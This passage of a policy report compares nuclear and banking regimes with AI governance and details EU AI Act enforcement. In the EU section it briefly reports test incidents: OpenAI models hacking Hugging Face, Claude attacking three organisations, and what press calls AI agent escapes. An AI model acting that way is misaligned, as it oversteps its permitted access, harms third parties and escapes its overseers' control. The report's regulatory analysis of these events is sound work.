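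| Smallest sufficient group (Schelling, Snidal) | The United States and China together, if restraint by one is worthless without the other | When both expect to gain more than they give up | One of them binds its own developers at real cost while the other stays free |
| Power transition (Organski and Kugler) | Neither power for both; each makes rules for its own side | Common rules only once the ranking is settled | A binding US-Chinese agreement while China is catching up |
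| Order-building after wars (Gilpin, Ikenberry) | The victor, which also limits itself | Just after a major war, or a comparable victory | Comprehensive binding rules in peacetime, between undefeated rivals |
| Great-power agreement (Drezner) | The United States, the EU and China, as the largest markets | When their preferences meet; until then, rival standards | An effective global rule that one of the three opposes |
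| Entrepreneurial leadership (Young) | A middle power, a secretariat or a skilled negotiator | Early for a text, later for one that binds host states | First texts that come only from the strongest states, with no broker involved |
| Institutional choice (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal) | An existing organisation, by using or changing its present rules | Early in old bodies; new bodies last | A new AI body that makes the first binding rule before anyone has tried the old ones |
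| Critical junctures (Krasner's catalytic events) | Whoever has legal authority and a draft when the shock comes | Within months or a few years of a serious incident | Serious incidents without new rules, or major rules without any incident |
| Regime complex (Carnegie Endowment, Tallberg and colleagues) | Many bodies, each for part of the problem | Declarations first, binding law in patches later | One central institution with authority over the rest |

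## Two earlier cases: nuclear technology and international banking

In 1946 only the United States could build an atomic bomb. In the mid-1980s an international bank almost had to have an office in New York or London. Governments tried to write binding rules for both activities while they were that concentrated, so they offer a fair but small test of the theories. Writers on AI rely heavily on the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Banking gets less attention, but it fits AI better in one respect, because the regulated parties were private firms.

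### The American offer of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. By March the US State Department had a plan, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the two groups behind it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the other consultants who drafted it did not trust inspection to catch a determined cheat, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be an obvious violation. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the Authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that no single state would inherit them all if the scheme collapsed.

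President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch rewrote parts of it, leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry and adding punishment for violators that no great power could veto in the Security Council. He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when a control system was working and penalties were in place, according to his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

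Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they would consider how to verify compliance only after that. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the great powers would keep their veto.

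The commission adopted Baruch's proposals 10-0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). But the commission could only make recommendations. The Security Council had to act on them, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The plan failed within weeks, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

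### Neither side would go first

The order of steps mattered because neither side could take back its first concession. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of raw materials. Moscow would therefore have given up one of these advantages while Washington kept its bombs, its factories and the freedom to walk away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk of conceding first to the Americans.

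A little arithmetic shows how a deal that benefits both sides can fail in either order. Suppose that working international control is worth *B* to each side, and that the side that moves first pays a cost *c* that it cannot recover. If it puts the chance that the other side will follow at *p*, it moves first only when

p · B > c, or p > c / B.

Suppose *B* is 50, Soviet disclosure costs 20 and American disarmament costs 40. A completed deal leaves the Soviet Union 30 better off and the United States 10 better off. In Baruch's order, the Soviet Union must believe there is more than a 40 percent chance that the United States will keep its word. In Gromyko's order, the United States must believe there is more than an 80 percent chance that the Soviet Union will. The numbers are invented, but in 1946 neither government trusted the other nearly that much.

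Negotiators usually limit each side's risk by dividing concessions into small steps. A State Department plan of December 1945 partly did this by letting one stage begin before the previous one was complete. A country can hand over its bombs a few at a time, but it is harder to reveal a secret in parts, because the location of a single plant may be most of the secret.

Inspection raised another difficulty that no timetable could solve. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a hidden bomb programme would also have learned a great deal about the defences of the Soviet Union, a closed country that had no bomb. The American military insisted on that much access, which Soviet leaders regarded as a danger to the state's survival.

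Although the veto took up much of the public argument, it probably mattered least. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whether or not the Security Council voted for it. But Baruch had told Americans so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he could not easily drop the demand.

A better draft might not have helped, because both governments could accept failure. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on his papers, shows that he shifted a little in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification, which suggests that Stalin was trying to repair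 its public image more than change its policy. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

Many American officials thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviets lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. Ikenberry's argument that a leader will trade some of its present power for lasting rules applies only if the leader expects to lose its lead soon, and in 1946 most of the key American officials did not.

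Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that it had enough separate causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. They also warn that this is a single episode and that its outcome is weaker evidence than the reasoning of the people involved.

The monopoly did produce a binding rule, but a domestic one. In August 1946, during the talks in New York, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic work under civilian control and cut off the exchange of atomic information with other countries. Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost its access too and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The law let the leading state protect its lead without other countries' consent, so Krasner's and Gilpin's versions of hegemonic theory explain it much better than they explain the Baruch Plan.

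### An agency, then a treaty between rivals

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of international control in a much smaller form. His "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations proposed an agency that would help countries use atomic energy for electricity and medicine. The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. Eight Western and allied governments began drafting the agency's statute, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into existence in July 1957.

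The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency required eighteen ratifications, including those of at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. This solved a problem that also troubles AI treaties, because the agency could not start without most of the countries that mattered, but no single one of them could block it. However, the agency inspected only projects that it assisted and states that asked for inspection, so the powers that had built their own nuclear industries could avoid inspection. Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, complained at the time that the system would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots.

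The Non-Proliferation Treaty made that division law. Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The proposal stalled for years because the United States wanted to share control of some nuclear forces with its NATO allies, and the Soviet Union would not accept any West German control over nuclear weapons. Once the United States gave up on sharing control, the two rivals moved quickly. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and opened the treaty for signature in July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970, after they, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

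Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but promise not to pass them on, to allow trade in peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this division of labour, in which the treaty sets out the commitments and the IAEA carries out the inspections.

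The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it formally covers host states, but it barely constrained what they built. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew by more than half between 1968 and the mid-1980s. Similarly, the United States and China could ratify a treaty on frontier AI that imposes real duties only on countries without a frontier developer.

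India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, then began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales, and their guidelines appeared in 1978. This Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and no power to punish. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export law, and buyers must comply or go without. France had refused to sign the treaty but joined the suppliers, whose informal arrangement required it to compromise its principles far less.

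### Why a duopoly managed what a monopoly could not

The simplest explanation is that the 1968 treaty required much less of the two powers than Baruch's 1946 proposal did. Baruch's proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme, while the treaty required neither to give up anything it badly wanted to keep. Both the number of powers and the content of the rule changed between the two dates, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered. If the United States had proposed in 1946 that it alone keep the bomb, the Soviet Union would certainly have refused.

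Even so, having two powers did help. Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), compare the superpowers to a cartel. A superpower that presses an ally to give up a weapons programme risks losing the ally to its rival. If both superpowers apply pressure, the ally can't escape it by switching sides. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers wanted this arrangement because France and China had become much harder to manage as allies once they had the bomb. But coercion takes so many resources that the cartel can use it on only a few states. Most have to comply willingly, in return for peaceful technology and some assurance that their neighbours are complying too.

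Historians disagree about how much credit the superpowers deserve for the treaty. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman overstate the importance of France and China and understate that of West Germany. In his view, strategic parity and mutual vulnerability forced both sides to accept the status quo in Europe, which led to the treaty. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations, rejects explanations based on superpower hegemony or détente and begins with the Irish resolution. The treaty's text partly supports this account, since its promises on peaceful technology and disarmament are the kind of concessions drafters add to win over weaker states. The history includes entrepreneurial leaders of the kind Young describes, but almost a decade passed before the two strongest states wanted what those leaders had proposed.

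The United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968, and the Soviet economy never came near what power transition theorists count as parity. But the two were equal in that each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Beyond that point extra warheads added little, and both could accept the existing ranking. A common rule between a leader and a rising challenger is still hard to reconcile with power transition theory, although the theory's defenders can answer that the rule did not change the contest between the two countries.

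One earlier treaty did restrain the nuclear powers themselves. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of war helped to produce the agreement, which came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The ban covered these tests because each country could detect them from outside the others' territory. It left out underground tests because the three could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell a small test from an earthquake.

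### Bank capital and the threat of closed doors

The danger in banking was that a bank's losses could exceed its capital and its failure could then bring down banks abroad. Capital is roughly the money a bank's shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a bank has lent out 100 and has capital of 5, losses of 6 on those loans make it insolvent. Its failure can spread because large banks lend to one another across borders. After the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, left foreign banks with unpaid claims, the central banks of the leading economies created a committee of supervisors at Basel in Switzerland at the end of 1974.

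The United States set the first numerical rules. In December 1981 the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the federal bank regulators, set minimum capital of 5 percent of assets for regional banks and 6 percent for small ones. They exempted the seventeen largest banks, which held most of the foreign loans. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts. The biggest American banks had lent developing countries well over twice their own capital, and in June 1983 the regulators brought them under the 5 percent rule. Later that year Congress had to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, which many voters saw as a rescue of reckless banks. Congress tied the money to the International Lending Supervision Act, which ordered regulators to enforce minimum capital and told officials to press other governments to strengthen theirs.

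American bankers had good reason to want that pressure, because banks with less capital could fund themselves more cheaply. If shareholders demand a return of 15 percent and deposits cost 8 percent, a bank with 6 percent capital pays 0.06 × 15 + 0.94 × 8, or 8.42 percent, for its funds. A rival with 3 percent capital pays 8.21 percent. International lenders often competed over margins of well under one percentage point, so a gap of 0.21 points could decide who got the business. Japanese banks, which held little capital on their books, won more than a third of international lending in the 1980s.

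The Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, took the matter to the Basel committee in 1984. The committee discussed it for more than two years without agreeing on a standard. Volcker then turned to the Bank of England, and in January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint proposal with a common definition of capital and a scheme that weighted loans by risk. They did not say they would shut out banks from countries that refused to follow, and had no need to, because between them they decided which banks could open or expand in New York and London.

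Japan agreed within months. The committee published a draft in December 1987, and in July 1988 the central bank governors endorsed the Basel Accord, which covered twelve countries. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, at least half of it in the most reliable form, mainly shareholders' equity. Rich countries' government bonds were weighted at 0 percent of face value, claims on those countries' banks at 20 percent, home mortgages at 50 percent and company loans at 100 percent. A bank with assets of 100 in each category had risk-weighted assets of 170 and needed capital of 13.6.

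The Accord became binding because governments put it into their own rules; it is not a treaty, and the committee has no legal authority. American regulators adopted it in January 1989, and the European Community adopted a directive that December. The full 8 percent was due at the end of 1992. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of the Accord, though most had no part in writing it.

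### Shared safety or a shifted cost

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, who wrote about the Accord as it took shape, saw it mainly as a solution to a common problem. Every regulator wanted safer banks, but none wanted to raise capital requirements alone and have its banks lose business to foreign competitors. The debt crisis convinced regulators that the danger was real, and a common minimum let them act together. But in Kapstein's account, it took American and British market power to start the move toward agreement.

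*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) gives a harsher reading. It argues that American policymakers proposed the Accord because of domestic politics, not a failure in international markets. Politicians had to satisfy voters who wanted banks punished and bankers who wanted relief from foreign competition. An international standard served both, because it kept the tougher rules at home and applied them to foreign banks too. On this view, some governments would have been better off with no agreement, and they signed only after the United States used its financial power to remove the option of leaving things as they were.

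The timing supports their account of how the deal came about, since two years of expert discussion had settled very little and a threat then produced a draft within twelve months. It is less clear whether the costs moved abroad. Japan won permission to count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on its banks' shareholdings as capital, a valuable concession during a stock market boom. In a 1996 study of bank share prices, John Wagster found that shareholders in Japanese banks had gained about 32 percent from the events leading to the Accord, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it shifted costs onto those banks. The rule began to hurt Japanese banks after 1990, when Tokyo share prices collapsed and wiped out much of that extra capital. The Americans may well have intended to shift the cost and largely failed to do so for the first two years.

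More important for the theories, two governments were enough to start the process. The United States and Britain controlled something foreign banks wanted, and their regulators could withhold it. This fits the prediction that clubs with a benefit to deny will emerge before regimes of general restraint. It also fits Drezner's account, in which great powers agree on a standard and impose it on others. But the process began when the leading financial power imposed a rule on its own banks at some cost. A crisis and Congress's control of money the banks needed explain that step better than hegemonic theory does.

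| Rule | Originators | First proposal | In force | Time taken | Who bears the obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1: United States | June 1946 | Never | None | All states, with American disarmament last |
| IAEA statute | 1 proposer, 12 drafters | December 1953 | July 1957 | Just over 3½ years | Mainly states that take the agency's help |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 main drafters, after an Irish proposal | 1958 | March 1970 | Over 11 years, or 2½ from the identical drafts | Mainly states without nuclear weapons |
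| Suppliers' guidelines | 7 exporters | 1975 | From 1978, through national export laws | About 3 years | Importing states |
| Basel Accord | 2, then 12 | January 1987 | From 1989 in national law, in full at the end of 1992 | 2 to 6 years | Internationally active banks |

The times depend a good deal on the starting date chosen. If we count from the American law of 1983 for the Accord, the first national rules took about five years instead of two. In both fields, once the strongest states had agreed on a text, the rest took two or three years. The long delays came before that agreement, and nobody in 1958 or 1983 could have predicted how long they would last.

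### Where the analogies with AI fail

Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, even where contractors ran the plants, so a government that signed a treaty could comply by changing its own orders. Private companies train frontier models, so the American or Chinese government would have to bind them by law, against the wishes of at least some of them. Banking is the better guide here because it also involved regulating private companies. But in 1981 American regulators already licensed banks, examined their books and could remove their managers, and the government would have to deal with the consequences if a large bank failed. Federal law gives American regulators no comparable powers over AI companies.

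Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Each new weapon needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes a large plant to make. The suppliers' guidelines work because a reactor is heavy, rare and expensive. Hatz notes that even scholars who favour controls on AI chips concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Concentration in the chip supply chain makes up for some of this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. He says the case for this agreement depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of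 computing power in a few places. Methods that need less computing power, or training spread over many small sites, would badly weaken that case.

Verification may be the hardest part. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and air samples could reveal a bomb test on the other side of the world. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves a search engine, and chips give off no radiation that inspectors could detect. Opinion is divided on how much this matters. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying AI rules could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for large training runs, but less so for what people do with a model afterwards. The dispute of 1946 would return in any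 case, because inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance would probably have enough to steal secrets.

Nuclear weapons also had a point of sufficiency, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent in AI. By the late 1960s another thousand warheads changed very little, so each superpower could more easily accept the other's arsenal. In AI, each more capable model still brings more money and military advantage. If AI has no point of sufficiency, the conditions of 1968 may never arrive, however much Chinese models narrow the gap. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that even the nuclear regime weakens when the great powers stop cooperating, so Keohane's hope that regimes outlive the conditions that created them has limits here too.

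The banking analogy fails on measurement. Bank regulators argued for years about what counted as capital, but accountants already produced the figures they were arguing about. Nobody can yet express the safety of a frontier model as a ratio. The closest thing to a common measure is the amount of computation used to train a model, which doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

China's developers also don't depend on foreign regulators the way Japan's banks did. Those banks needed access to New York and London, and their government relied on the United States for its defence. Alibaba and DeepSeek can sell to a huge market at home and give their weights away everywhere else, and their government is America's main rival. They would have much less reason to comply with an American and British standard for AI models backed by the same kind of hint as in 1987. Washington's leverage over them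 comes mostly from their need for advanced chips.

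## The EU AI Act: binding rules from a large market with little frontier development

The European Union has no frontier developer, but its AI Act of 2024 can bind foreign ones because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million mostly well-off consumers. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Legislators added the chapter that applies to frontier developers, on general-purpose models, late in the drafting, after ChatGPT became popular. The EU relies on control over access to its market, much like the bank regulators of 1987, who could keep foreign banks out of New York and London. But those regulators also supervised some of the world's largest banks, whereas nearly every frontier developer covered by the EU's chapter has its headquarters abroad.

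### From the EU market to a developer in San Francisco

The chapter applies once a developer places a model on the EU market, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* explicitly includes providers from outside the Union. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* defines placing on the market as making something available there for the first time. A free download counts, since no payment is required.

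A firm cannot avoid the rules by selling only a finished product. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider offers a chatbot or other system built on it. The Commission's *General FAQ* applies the same reasoning to a model used only inside the firm, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to deal with the authorities.

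PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The provider must also have a policy for respecting European copyright and publish a summary of the material it trained the model on. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk.

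The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers serious effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights that can spread through the products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's 10^26, so the EU's stricter duties can apply to models that California would not call frontier models. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning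 from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold. It may need both powers if developers learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less computation.

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Open-source models at this level are not exempt, so a Chinese developer that gives one to Europeans for free must carry out the same evaluations as OpenAI. This duty would be harder to enforce against a developer without European offices or revenue, because it has little to lose. A recall also would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

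None of these duties limits how capable a model may be, and the Act does not quantify how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Each developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The code is voluntary, but a provider may use it to demonstrate compliance until Europe has formal technical standards. A provider that does not follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

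By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act, and the first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. Meta and the Chinese firms still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

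The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The European Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office, the unit responsible for general-purpose models, had begun enforcement on 2 August 2026.

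Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require a provider to supply its documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. If that is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts to test it. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

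Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum above €9 billion. The 3 percent ceiling is lower than those in the EU's data protection law (4 percent) and its law on online platforms (6 percent). Lawfare also describes a separate 1 percent ceiling for ignoring a request for information, but the text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3 percent ceiling to that offence too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

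### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish a summary was then a year old, at least for new models, which suggests that some firms may take little notice of a rule before anyone can enforce it.

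The Commission already had new incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

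In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) and three other outlets that both firms had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

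Some news reports prematurely called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, and a spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission has not fined a model provider, ordered one to change a model or found a breach. The Act therefore has not met the enforcement test, although it looks more likely to do so than it did in the summer.

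Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers a model during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the exclusion for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute, on similar grounds, whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during a test but begin to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission could also argue from Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment.

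The official's reading is workable, but under it the law applies to an escape only after it has happened. If the courts take the narrower view that most pre-release testing is exempt, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally for months and take on the main EU duties only when it released the model to Europeans.

It is harder to tell whether the Act meets the constraint test, which requires that it has changed how developers build or release models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the Act required it. Reporting incidents to a regulator is a more plausible example of a change, since no American federal rule specifically requires it, but both companies also disclosed incidents to the public. Outsiders cannot know what the companies would have kept private without the Act.

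### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring, schooling and credit. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules will now apply to most of these systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

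The Omnibus did not change the core of the general-purpose chapter. The Commission's online text marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51, 53, 91 and 101 have no marks. The Commission's power to enforce these rules also took effect on the planned date. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* even lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office.

The EU probably postponed the high-risk rules because thousands of European businesses sell or use high-risk systems, and many had complained about the cost. The systemic-risk duties fall on a few large companies, most of them American. That made the frontier rules easier to keep in place than the rest of the Act, but it also supports President Trump's complaint that the EU uses its technology laws against American firms.

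### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term Brussels Effect in 2012. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions under which firms will follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, and treating markets differently must be costly for firms.

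The EU's market is large enough for most firms to want to stay, but they can still leave or arrive late. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-processing model from European customers because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. Bradford's theory also assumes that the seller decides whether to serve Europe, but the American order of June 2026 took that decision away from the seller. While the order kept Mythos and Fable from foreign users, Europe's market gave Brussels no influence over those models.

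The EU's regulatory capacity is improving from a low base. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other firms' models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself. Until those are ready, it depends heavily on what providers choose to tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), criticises this dependence and calls for the EU to build the means to check claims about computing power and test results.

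The EU's rules for general-purpose models are strict compared with other countries' rules. They are less strict relative to the danger, because they mostly require developers to study and manage risks and leave them much of the judgement about when to stop. The delay for high-risk systems shows that the EU has become less willing to impose strict rules since 2024.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules target consumer markets rather than capital, which can move abroad to escape them. European customers stay in Europe, so a developer cannot avoid rules on selling to them by moving its headquarters. This gives the EU leverage over the release of models, but less over training and internal testing, which a developer can do in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The research exclusion makes that easier.

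### One model or two

Researchers disagree most about the last condition, non-divisibility. If a developer that wants to sell in Europe can either make a separate European version or apply the EU's rules everywhere, it will choose whichever adds less to its costs.

| What the EU rule requires | Separate EU version | Compliance worldwide | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the model | 40 million | 25 million | Comply everywhere |
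| Different paperwork | 2 million | 25 million | Comply in Europe only |
| A change to the model that also delays its release | 40 million | 55 million | Comply in Europe only |

In the first row, the developer saves 15 million by offering one model worldwide, and customers in Brazil get European protection even though Brazil has not acted. In the second, it saves 23 million by writing extra documents for Brussels, and the EU's law has no effect elsewhere. The third row adds 30 million for sales lost outside Europe while the developer waits, so offering one model worldwide no longer saves money. When developers are competing to release models quickly, a delay of a few weeks could matter more than the whole cost of compliance. The developer can also leave the European market. If it earns only 20 million a year there, no option that changes the model is worth its cost in the first year.

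Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI belongs mostly in the second row. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, firms had to rebuild their data storage and processing systems, and maintaining a weaker set for other countries made no sense. With AI, firms can use the same trained model everywhere and vary the risk assessments and disclosures around it. Training the model is the expensive part, so once that is done, it costs little to give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those requirements early enough to influence developers.

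Iradukunda (2025), as Schwab and colleagues also report, puts the EU's Code of Practice in the first row. The code's safety measures apply to the model, not the products around it. Adapting a model for each market is expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for the firms that signed it.

The two disagree less than they seem to, because they have different duties in mind. A firm can easily write a training-data summary for one market. Security is hard to limit to one market, because a thief who steals the weights in Oregon has the same model that Europeans use. An evaluation also covers every copy of a model, though the developer need not act on the results outside Europe. Filters that refuse certain requests fall in between, since a company can switch them on or off depending on where a user lives. Iradukunda is probably right about security and testing, the parts of the code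 that matter most for dangerous capabilities. But developers already did much of this work for their own reasons, so the code may have spread a practice that was already common.

### Whether other governments have followed

EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them, as many did with data protection. The best evidence on whether this is happening for general-purpose AI is a mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026. Five researchers spent June and July studying texts from the EU and nineteen states and territories on six continents. They coded each provision separately and had an outside expert check the findings for each place. Unlike earlier surveys, theirs recorded an absence as a result when a complete search found nothing.

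Other governments have copied the subjects the EU regulates, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, much more than its use of binding law. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the sample are legally binding. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. They are mostly older kinds of law that also apply to it, and four in five of the authorities involved already had their mandates before they were given responsibility for general-purpose AI.

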